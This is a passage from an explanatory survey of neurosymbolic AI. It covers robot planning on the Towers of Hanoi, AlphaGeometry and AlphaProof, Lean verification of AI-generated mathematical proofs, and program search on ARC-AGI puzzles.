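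The second step, finding out why the network reported a red light, needs different tools. An engineer would have to study the network itself, as with any other opaque network, for example by tracing which of its internal components respond to which parts of the picture. DeepProbLog makes the task smaller, because the engineer has to explain 21 concepts instead of a whole driving policy, and can at least check the concepts one by one. Even if the concepts were correctly named, the explanation would be incomplete. A network might recognise pedestrians reliably in its test pictures because they usually appear near pavements, and neither the rule nor the concept score would show this.

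Researchers have rarely tested whether explanations of this kind help the people who receive them. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. About 45% of the studies built hybrid systems, and these studies often reported traceable reasoning as a benefit. The 273 studies measured success in so many ways that their results are hard to compare, and few involved human subjects.

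## A robot that solves the Towers of Hanoi: symbolic planner against end-to-end model

DeepProbLog's users have to write its rules themselves, but researchers at Tufts University and the Austrian Institute of Technology have built a robot controller that infers its rules from demonstrations. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares this neurosymbolic system with π0, a large pretrained robot model, on a simulated Towers of Hanoi puzzle. With three blocks, the neurosymbolic system succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the better of two versions of π0. Training it took roughly a hundredth of the energy. However, most of the gap in success rate on three blocks seems to come from how accurately each system handles blocks, not from how well it plans.

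### The puzzle and the end-to-end model

In the usual puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Duggan and colleagues replaced the disks and pegs with numbered blocks and three flat areas, which are easier for a robot arm. The player has to move all the other blocks to the spare area, move the largest block, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra block therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15.

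π0 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and produces movements of the robot. Developers start from a network pretrained on pictures and text, add a part that generates actions, and train the whole on recordings of robots at work. "End-to-end" means that there are no separate programs for recognising objects or planning. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, has released it openly, so Duggan and colleagues could continue its training on their own puzzle, a step known as fine-tuning.

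The end-to-end version received the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the rest. The planner-guided version received a correct, optimal plan one command at a time, such as "Pick the blue block", and got the next command only after the simulator confirmed that the previous one was complete.

### How the symbolic system gets its rules

*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the neurosymbolic system. Someone demonstrates individual moves, and the system stores a picture from before and after each one. A person then labels the move and points out which pictures show the same arrangement of blocks. This produces a graph of arrangements linked by moves. With three blocks and three areas, there are 27 legal arrangements, since each block can be in any area and the size rule fixes the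 order within a stack.

Next, a logic solver searches for the simplest set of rules that would generate exactly this graph. It writes them in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation in which every action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A hand-written rule for this puzzle might read:

Moving block B from X to Y has four preconditions: B is on X, nothing is on B, nothing is on Y, and B is smaller than Y. The effects are that B is on Y and no longer on X, X is clear, and Y is not.

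Here X and Y can be blocks or areas, and an area counts as larger than any block. The solver receives no vocabulary, so names such as "smaller than" are a reader's interpretation of what it finds. The rule mentions no particular block, so it also covers a fourth block. The classical planner MetricFF then searches for a sequence of legal moves from the start to the goal.

Neural networks carry out the moves. Each is a diffusion policy, a network trained to remove random noise that has been added to demonstrated movements. To produce a new movement, it starts from noise and refines it. The system divides each move into steps, such as reaching for the block and gripping it, and gives the network only the positions of the relevant objects, measured from the gripper. Picking up a block on the left then looks much like picking one up on the right, so the network can learn from a few examples.

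In the 2025 tests, the simulator supplied the objects' positions. For the comparison with π0, Duggan and colleagues gave both systems the same two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist. They trained an object detector and a small additional model to turn the neurosymbolic system's images into three-dimensional positions.

### Success rates and energy

π0 trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete three-block solutions and half starting from random legal positions. The neurosymbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed the whole puzzle being solved. Neither system trained on the four-block puzzle.

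| | End-to-end π0 | Planner-guided π0 | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success on three blocks | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Average progress on three blocks | 49.6% | 23.9% | 97.3% |
| Success on four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block attempt (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |
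| Energy per four-block attempt (kilojoules) | 5.77 | 4.96 | 1.44 |

Duggan and colleagues say these averages come from 50 attempts, but some of the rates, including the 95%, do not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50. The difference between the two systems is far too large for this to matter much.

Fine-tuning each version of π0 took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, while training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes. Fine-tuning the end-to-end version used 19 kilowatt-hours, about 80 times the 0.24 used to train the neurosymbolic system. These figures exclude π0's original training. Including it would widen the gap for anyone who wanted only to solve this puzzle, but that training also serves many other tasks. The published table has no separate entry for training the object detector.

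In operation, the neurosymbolic system needed no graphics processor and drew 19 watts, compared with about 115 for π0. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* puts the system's execution energy at 5% of a VLA's. Based on the conference paper's figures, it used about 8% as much energy as end-to-end π0 for a single move, 10% for three blocks and 25% for four. π0's energy use on four blocks was lower than it would otherwise have been because its attempts failed and ended early. Energy per solved puzzle is a more useful measure, and on three blocks end-to-end π0 used about 27 times as much as the neurosymbolic system.

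### Planning or execution?

Planner-guided π0 had correct plans and still did not solve a single puzzle, which suggests that poor planning was not the only reason π0 failed. It was also much worse than end-to-end π0 at single moves. Duggan and colleagues found that most failures were errors of movement. The robot often tried again after missing a block, but repeatedly failed to reach the right position. They had not expected the planner-guided version to do worse. One explanation they offer is that its many different commands made precise movement harder to learn, while the end-to-end version partly memorised the whole three-block routine.

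Errors accumulate over a series of moves just as they do over a chain of reasoning steps. As an illustration, if the moves were independent, end-to-end π0 would solve three blocks with probability 0.87⁷, or 38%. The same calculation for the other cases gives these rates:

| | 7 moves, calculated | Three blocks, observed | 15 moves, calculated | Four blocks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end π0 | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
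| Planner-guided π0 | 3% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Neurosymbolic system | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |

On three blocks, the difference in how well the systems handle blocks could produce roughly the observed gap even if they all planned perfectly. The close match is partly luck, because this estimate assumes that each move succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, many of end-to-end π0's attempts failed within the first 4 of 14 pick-and-place steps, and those that got further usually finished.

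With four blocks, the correct first move is to the middle area, whereas with three it is to the right. Both versions of π0 tended to go right in the four-block task. End-to-end π0 failed at planning because it repeated a routine that did not suit four blocks. Planner-guided π0 received an instruction to use the middle area but did not follow it.

This complicates the reading in Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which treats the experiment as further evidence that language models and related models fail to generalise as this puzzle grows. That reading fits the result for end-to-end π0 on four blocks, but it does not explain why a model with the right plan failed on three. Marcus acknowledges that the winning system is purpose-built and that a general one would have to work out what each new task needs.

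Duggan and colleagues also tested planning without a robot. They gave three vision-language models the rules and pictures of the start and goal, and asked for a list of commands. Of GPT-5's 50 plans, 84% were optimal and 16% were invalid. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, and PaliGemma, with 3 billion, produced no valid plans. GPT-5 took an average of 63 seconds per plan, and the researchers had no data on its energy use.

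They conclude from this that such models are not reliable or energy-efficient planners, which is too broad. Results from the two small models are weak evidence about large ones, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models. In *Triplet2Track* (2026), a study of other long robot tasks, planning with a vision-language model alone reached 98.8% accuracy, though it took over 200 seconds. A classical planner is still the sensible choice for the Towers of Hanoi because it is fast and its plans always follow the rules it is given.

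### What the symbolic system had in its favour

Duggan and colleagues are right that nobody wrote the puzzle's rules into their system, but the people who labelled the moves and matched the pictures supplied much of the same information. The method treats the graph as complete, so a missing link means that the move is illegal. The demonstrator therefore teaches the size rule by never putting a larger block on a smaller one. End-to-end π0 had to learn that rule from recordings that did not mark the absence of a move as significant.

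The separate object detector also helped by giving the movement networks the positions of the relevant blocks, while π0 had to learn from its 300 episodes which parts of each image mattered. This advantage comes from the modular design of perception and control, and a system without symbolic rules could also use a detector.

The puzzle is almost ideal for a planner because it has few objects, exact rules and a goal that takes one line to state, and everything relevant is visible. Folding a crumpled shirt has none of these properties, and it is unclear what a list of legal arrangements would contain.

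The fine-tuning of π0 also had a problem, which Duggan and colleagues disclose in a footnote. By default, the official software applies a conversion meant for recordings that give the robot's target positions. They left it on, although their recordings already gave displacements. They say that turning it off did not change the overall pattern, but they do not give the new scores. Those scores would be useful because most of π0's failures were failures to reach the right position, and an unsuitable action setting could have contributed to them.

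By the standards for a fair test set out earlier, the comparison does well on matching the cameras and measuring energy. It does less well on the strength of the competing model, since π0 dates from 2024, and on the independence of the testers, since three of the four researchers had helped to build the neurosymbolic system.

### Newer models on the same puzzle

A more recent experiment addresses some of these objections. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a real robot arm and a four-disk puzzle with pegs. The models tested for comparison included π0.5, the successor to π0, and Cosmos Policy, a robot model built on video prediction. After training on complete solutions, both made single moves perfectly. Over the full 15 moves, Cosmos Policy completed 76% of the task on average and π0.5 completed 23%. When the training recordings covered at most five moves,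 these figures fell to 5% and 3%.

The system that Xu and colleagues built completed 99.6% with full solutions and 100% with short recordings. It groups camera images into a limited set of states and searches for the shortest route through them. It chooses the states so that its movement network can reliably get from one to the next. In a simulated version, choosing states this way gave about 90% success at best, compared with 40% when the system grouped states by similarity alone.

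This confirms the gap on long sequences and narrows the claim about what closes it, because search over learned states was enough. Those states are discrete, but they have no stated meaning, and nobody labelled moves or inferred readable rules. This approach gives the reliability of a planner without the interpretability that advocates expect from symbols. Symbolic methods still played a part, since a symbolic planner generated the legal moves in the practice recordings. The test was small, with six puzzles and three attempts at each.

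### Adding structure to a vision-language-action model

Developers can also keep the VLA and add symbolic structure around it. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed grammar to turn an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into the steps pick, place and close. The VLA carries out one step at a time. The system moves to the next step when a small network classifies the current one as complete and, for picking and placing, the gripper's state is consistent with that.

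With five demonstrations per task, NS-VLA succeeded in 42.0% of attempts on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks. The same VLA without the additions succeeded in 29.3%. On a real arm, the two scored 60% and 40% respectively, over 100 trials each. Little of the gain came directly from the symbolic step tracker. Removing it after training lowered success on the simulated tasks from 40.6% to 38.0%, while leaving out a stage of practice in the simulator lowered it to 28.2%.

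The plain VLA's results also varied widely across its three training runs, averaging 29.5% with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. In the test of individual components, the version without step-by-step instructions never succeeded. If that was one of the three runs, the other two averaged about 44%, almost the same as NS-VLA's 45.3%. The added structure may have helped mainly by preventing failed training runs rather than by improving reasoning.

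Tracking progress seems to help more when the camera image doesn't show which stage a task has reached. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a planner that records completed stages and calls a VLA for each new one. Average success on three real tasks rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. On two simulated benchmarks the gains were only about 4 and 6 percentage points.

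Some improvements need no symbolic rules about the task. In *SkipVLA* (2026), a conventional motion planner moves the arm through empty space and the VLA does the rest. On one set of simulated tasks, this raised a small VLA's success rate from 39% to 82%, which fits the finding that much of π0's difficulty was with movement.

In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller design, in which a task graph determines which steps are allowed and a memory records what has happened. So far they have tested only a way of directing π0.5's visual attention, so their results are not evidence for the graph or the memory. In 75 trials, a version without its expected visual cue completed 20 of 25 attempts, and two guided versions each completed all 25.

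### Learning readable rules from play

SymSkill (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Tufts system but needs less labelling. It compares the facts before and after every example of an action. Facts that were true before all the examples become preconditions, and facts that changed in all of them become effects. From about five minutes of recorded play with kitchen objects, it learned that a robot has to take the lid off a pan before taking something out.

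The same method turns coincidences into rules. In every recording of someone picking an item from a red plate, the item also met a condition about its position relative to a white plate, so SymSkill made that condition a requirement. The planner will follow this mistaken rule until someone spots it, which is easier to do by reading a list of rules than by looking inside a neural network.

In simulation, SymSkill averaged 85% on 12 single-step tasks after 5 to 10 demonstrations of each. When it could not check its progress and replan, it averaged 65%. When Shao and colleagues replaced its movement controller with a diffusion policy, the average fell to 3.3%, so the symbols were of little use without a controller that could learn from so few examples. The system was given the exact positions of objects, and the study did not compare it with a VLA. The study shows that a robot can learn usable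 rules from little data, but not that such a robot would beat a current end-to-end model.

Those models are still improving. Physical Intelligence says that its later π0.7 performs long household tasks and recombines skills in new ways, and credits more varied training data and more detailed prompts. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the researchers describe this more cautiously, as "early signs" of such generalisation. Household tasks are a broader test than a block puzzle, but they do not show whether π0.7 could make 15 dependent moves under a strict rule. Developers have also begun to let large models write the symbolic part. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes NVIDIA's work on "agentic robotics", in which frontier AI agents write interpretable code for physical robots.

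## Mathematical proof: neural search with symbolic checking

Neurosymbolic AI has had its clearest successes in mathematics. A neural network can propose a step that may be wrong, and a program with exact rules can test it, without the camera and gripper errors that complicate robotics. But the symbolic program's role has changed as networks have grown. In AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, a symbolic engine did much of the reasoning. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, learned from whether the proof checker Lean accepted its proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found a proof that solved a famous problem about fluid flow, and another model then translated it into Lean for checking.

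### AlphaGeometry's loop

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe how AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. They tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

Their simplest example is to prove that if the sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal. The symbolic engine starts from AB = AC and applies its rules until they yield nothing new, but this doesn't prove the theorem. A language model then adds a point, D, halfway between B and C, and the engine runs again. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems the engine and the model alternate for up to 16 rounds, while the system keeps the 512 most promising sequences of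 added points.

Mathematicians call a point like D an auxiliary construction. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce new objects, and that many hard proofs need them. One could add any of infinitely many points to a figure, so the difficulty is choosing a useful one.

The engine has two parts. One applies if-then rules to facts such as "these three points lie on a line". The other turns equal angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them. If a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, then b and d both lie halfway between a and c, so b = d. The engine alternates between the two parts until neither produces a new fact, which usually takes seconds or a few minutes on ordinary processors.

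Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh and colleagues used the symbolic engine to make training data. They generated nearly a billion random figures, had the engine derive what it could from each, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. If a proof relied on a point that the theorem did not mention, that point became an example of a useful auxiliary construction. The process ran on 100,000 processors for three days and produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included auxiliary constructions. The language model was trained only on this data and had 151 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

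### How much the engine could do alone

Trinh and colleagues tested their system on 30 IMO problems set since 2000, and then removed or replaced parts of it:

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| If-then rules | 7 |
| If-then rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
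| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The symbolic engine solved 14 problems alone, and adding the trained model raised the total to 25. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when the model was trained on only a fifth of the data, and 21 when the search kept 8 sequences of constructions instead of 512.

Later researchers solved many more problems with purely symbolic methods. Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and manipulates them algebraically. Trinh and colleagues credited it with solving ten problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, although they could translate only 26 of the 30 problems into a form that their software accepted. It solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. Running it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, solved 21 problems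 on a laptop with five minutes per problem. The average IMO silver medallist would have solved 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, though people can't read its algebra as a geometric argument.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with an even simpler method that added points at random. It solved 25 problems, as many as Trinh and colleagues had reported. Their full system, HAGeo, favours points with a suggestive property, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle in a numerical drawing of the figure. HAGeo solved 28 problems without a neural network.

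The comparison was unfair because the symbolic systems in it were weak. The heuristics that scored 18 relied on fixed templates, whereas HAGeo looks for promising points in each figure and has an engine about 20 times as fast. Random guessing works only because the engine can test each guess with little computation and discard the useless ones. The test set is also relatively easy, which makes all these systems look better. Its problems average 2.85 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.47 for a set of 409 problems that Duan and colleagues assembled.

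DeepMind improved both halves of its own system. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a symbolic engine about a hundred times faster and a language model based on Gemini, Google's family of large models. Duan and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems. When its developers also counted problems that the first AlphaGeometry could not express in its specialised language, such as those about geometric inequalities, the first system's score fell from 25 out of 30 to 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000.

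Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong. A symbolic engine is only as reliable as its rules and code, and AlphaGeometry's engine was built for one research project. Lean is a general-purpose checker that mathematicians throughout the field use, and the same core program checks every proof written in it.

### AlphaProof and the checker as a teacher

A Lean user states a theorem, then applies commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the user can apply one tactic to assume "P and Q" and another to split the goal into Q and P, both of which follow from the assumption. Lean's core, the kernel, then checks the complete proof. Users can build on Mathlib, a public library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

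*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) turns this process into a game for AlphaProof. A position in the game is a list of assumptions and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. AlphaProof loses one point for each move, so a shorter proof scores higher. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts, which rewards dividing a problem evenly.

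A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search then picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · π · √N / (n + 1)

Here π is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this position, and n is the number of times it has tried this tactic. The factor c sets how much the search explores. The full formula has one more setting, for how strongly the search follows π. Q equals γ^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a discount factor, so Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain. The search tries tactics with a high π early, but their advantage shrinks with every visit unless Q is high. Lean executes every tactic and rejects invalid ones.

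AlphaProof's network first learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several ways. This produced some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and learned only from attempts that produced a proof or disproof Lean had verified.

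Lean made this training possible because it checked the proofs automatically, so no person had to mark them. It also made translation mistakes fairly harmless, since a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute. A network trained on proofs that merely looked convincing could have learned to write convincing proofs that were wrong.

For each of the hardest problems, Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trained further on these before trying the original again.

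At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants had solved, after two to three days of extra training on each. It failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. The two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

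AlphaProof's results took an enormous amount of computing power. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for a day), and the main stage of reinforcement learning took another 80,000. One chip would have needed almost 500 years. Using more computation on each new problem also helped. On a collection of past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes per problem and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days per problem. The exact checker let DeepMind use more computing power to get better proofs, but it did not make AlphaProof efficient.

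### Olympiad gold without a checker

A year later, large language models did better without Lean. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each earned full marks on five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Both systems worked entirely in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems for them, and graders judged the proofs by reading them.

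This weakened the idea that such reasoning requires a symbolic component. The earlier systems had depended heavily on symbolic checking, both to produce training data and to search among possible steps. The comparison is inexact because the problems change each year, but the newer systems also covered all the subjects with one method. AlphaProof had to leave geometry to a separate program because Mathlib lacked much of what olympiad geometry requires.

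The 2025 results show that a system can write olympiad proofs without formal checking as it works, but they don't rule out formal checking during its training. The evidence on scaling suggests that reinforcement learning has helped most in subjects where software can mark the answers. Informal olympiad proofs are also unusually easy to judge, because the problems have known solutions and the proofs are only a few pages long.

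### Where Lean entered in 2026

Open problems in mathematics have no known answers to check results against, and by the summer of 2026 AI companies were releasing Lean proofs with their results. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI used an internal version of its next major model on ten problems where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI published solutions to all ten, with Lean versions, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

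The result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as water and air, followed in September. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can. If a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

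According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased language model worked in groups that exchanged messages. They could run code and consult a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

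Lean was therefore used at the end. The agents could run code, so they may have used Lean earlier, but OpenAI does not mention it as part of the search or say whether it supplied rewards during the model's training.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on similar problems with Anthropic's language models. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down in the same way when an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that they too verified their proof in Lean.

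In December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces match continuously if each can be turned into the other without tearing. The conjecture held that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample, called an exotic sphere, that matches it continuously but not smoothly.

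GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains how the formal proof relates to the six papers that came with it. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, to distinguish the exotic spheres from the ordinary one. The Lean proof instead involves counting objects called monopoles. A public build ran Lean on the released files, and Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the standard axioms and has no gaps.

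So the conjecture is false, but Lean has not checked the lead paper's argument, and the formal theorem does not cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, welcomed the knot-theory argument, which uses a theory Morrison helped to develop, but regretted that it had no Lean proof and joked that it might be "nonsense". Morrison has started a project to write a Lean proof and invited others to set their own AI systems to work on it.

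### Did the checker or the scale do the work?

The best argument for a symbolic checker is how much it saves people from having to trust. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which would take one person more than 700 years to read at a normal speed without a break. Nobody has to read them, because Lean can check the final proof. Most of the agents' arguments can be wrong, as long as one passes the check. The extreme case is in geometry, where guessing points at random solved 25 olympiad problems.

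Checking also lets people use a result even if they distrust its source. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the Lean version the most important part of the release, because anyone can run it rather than take the company's word for the mathematics.

Those who credit scale can point out that the proof existed before GPT-6 Astra began to translate it into Lean, and that its correctness did not depend on Lean. A large language model also did the translation, which would once have taken experts a long time. OpenAI says it launched the project partly because its new model was much more capable than earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". In 2025, similar models had already reached olympiad gold without a checker.

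Each explanation is right about different systems. AlphaGeometry could do little without its engine, and AlphaProof could not have learned as it did without Lean. For Navier–Stokes, scale better explains how the agents found the proof, and Lean let outsiders rely on it so soon. The main uncertainty is whether Lean's proof checks helped train OpenAI's model. If they did, symbolic checking contributed to the discovery even though it came last in the published sequence. Training the same model with and without those checks would show how much they matter.

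On this evidence, symbolic checking can replace scale only in a narrow area such as olympiad geometry, where a system running on a laptop can do well. In research mathematics, checking has made large networks more valuable because it removes much of the risk in using their output.

### What a checked proof does not guarantee

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. One can therefore prove that some natural number other than 5 gives 0 when 5 is subtracted from it, using 3 as the example. The proof is valid, but most people writing that statement would have meant ordinary subtraction, which makes it false. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

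A real example is a 2004 IMO problem that asks for a proof that a certain point lies on side BC of a triangle. AlphaGeometry received a version in which the point only had to lie on the line through B and C, which continues past both corners. It proved this version, and Trinh and colleagues note that its more general theorem does not guarantee that the point lies between B and C.

An untrusted model can safely translate a proof into Lean, because Lean will reject a bad translation, but Lean can't detect whether the theorem itself was mistranslated. Before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on the first attempt, and only a third of the combinatorics problems. Today's models are far better, but people still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is much less work than reading the proof, though it can be demanding when the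 definitions are elaborate, as in four-dimensional geometry. The first question in Go Check Yourself's audit of the December proof, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), is whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden extra assumptions.

Describing a correct theorem requires the same care. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settles the official prize question, which allows a smooth outside force. Someone who hears only that "the equations of fluid flow break down" may assume that this happens without an outside force, which is a different statement.

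The checking itself also carries practical risks. A Lean file can contain a placeholder where a step is missing, or add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove. Hubert and colleagues therefore ran each finished proof through the standard Lean program again and confirmed that it used only Lean's three usual axioms.

A checker of this kind needs exact definitions, agreed rules and a quick way to apply them, and few subjects have all three. Even within mathematics, Trinh and colleagues say that combinatorics lacked mature formal definitions. AlphaProof solved 20.3% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra. Hubert and colleagues add that research often requires new concepts, not just proofs about concepts already in a library. Lean can check a theorem about a new concept, but not whether the concept is worthwhile.

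Software comes closest to mathematics, because a program's behaviour follows from exact rules. CompCert, which compiles C programs into machine code, has a formal proof of correctness, but projects like it have taken experts a great deal of work. For a physical system such as a car, someone also has to specify what safe behaviour is and show that the formal model matches conditions on the road. In medicine or law, much of the disagreement is about facts and about what words should mean. A proof checker could confirm that a diagnosis follows from a set of premises, but doctors would still have to examine the patient to check the premises.

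## ARC-AGI puzzles: program search against neural models

ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can work out an unknown rule from a few examples. Neural networks did poorly on them for years, and advocates of neurosymbolic AI argued that solving them might require combining networks with symbols. By November 2026, the best large language model scored 95.8% on the second version of the puzzles. AlexNot, which searches for programs without using a neural network, solves about one in eight, but each costs a tiny fraction of a cent. Other systems use a language model to write and test programs, and one of these reached 87% on modest hardware.

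### What the puzzles test

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example, with B for blue, R for red and a dot for an empty cell:

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
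B . .    . . R   . B .    . R .   B B .
B . . -> . . R   . . B -> R . .   . . . -> ?
B B .    . R R   . . .    . . .   B . .
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and turn blue into red. The answer therefore has red in the second and third cells of the top row and the last cell of the bottom row.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, not how much it already knows. Efficiency matters because a system with unlimited resources could solve any puzzle by trying every possibility. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and two to six examples are too few to train an ordinary network. To keep the puzzles fair, the rules use only "core knowledge" that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and telling same from different, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving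 is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute force could solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. Most people can solve most of them, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

Version 3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. At each step, an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. To score 100%, it must finish every level of every game in no more actions than a human baseline. VERSES, the active-inference company, has said it plans to attempt version 3.

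ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, divides version 2's test puzzles into three sets of 120. Anyone can study the public set while building a system. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test companies' models and to rank entries during its yearly contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. It uses the private set for the final ranking. Scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

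### Searching for a program

Program search treats the hidden rule as a short computer program. A developer writes a small language of grid operations, such as mirror, rotate, crop and recolour. The system tries combinations of these operations until one turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the test grid. The program "mirror left to right, then recolour blue to red" solves the invented puzzle.

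Short programs are preferable because a long one can fit the examples without capturing the rule. A program could simply store the two example outputs, for instance, but it would be useless on the test grid. With ten possible colours, writing out a 3 by 3 grid takes about 30 bits, so storing both outputs takes about 60. Picking one operation from a list of 100 takes 6.6 bits, so the two-step program takes only 13. A searcher can therefore look for the candidate with the lowest

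total length = length of the program + length of the corrections its outputs still need

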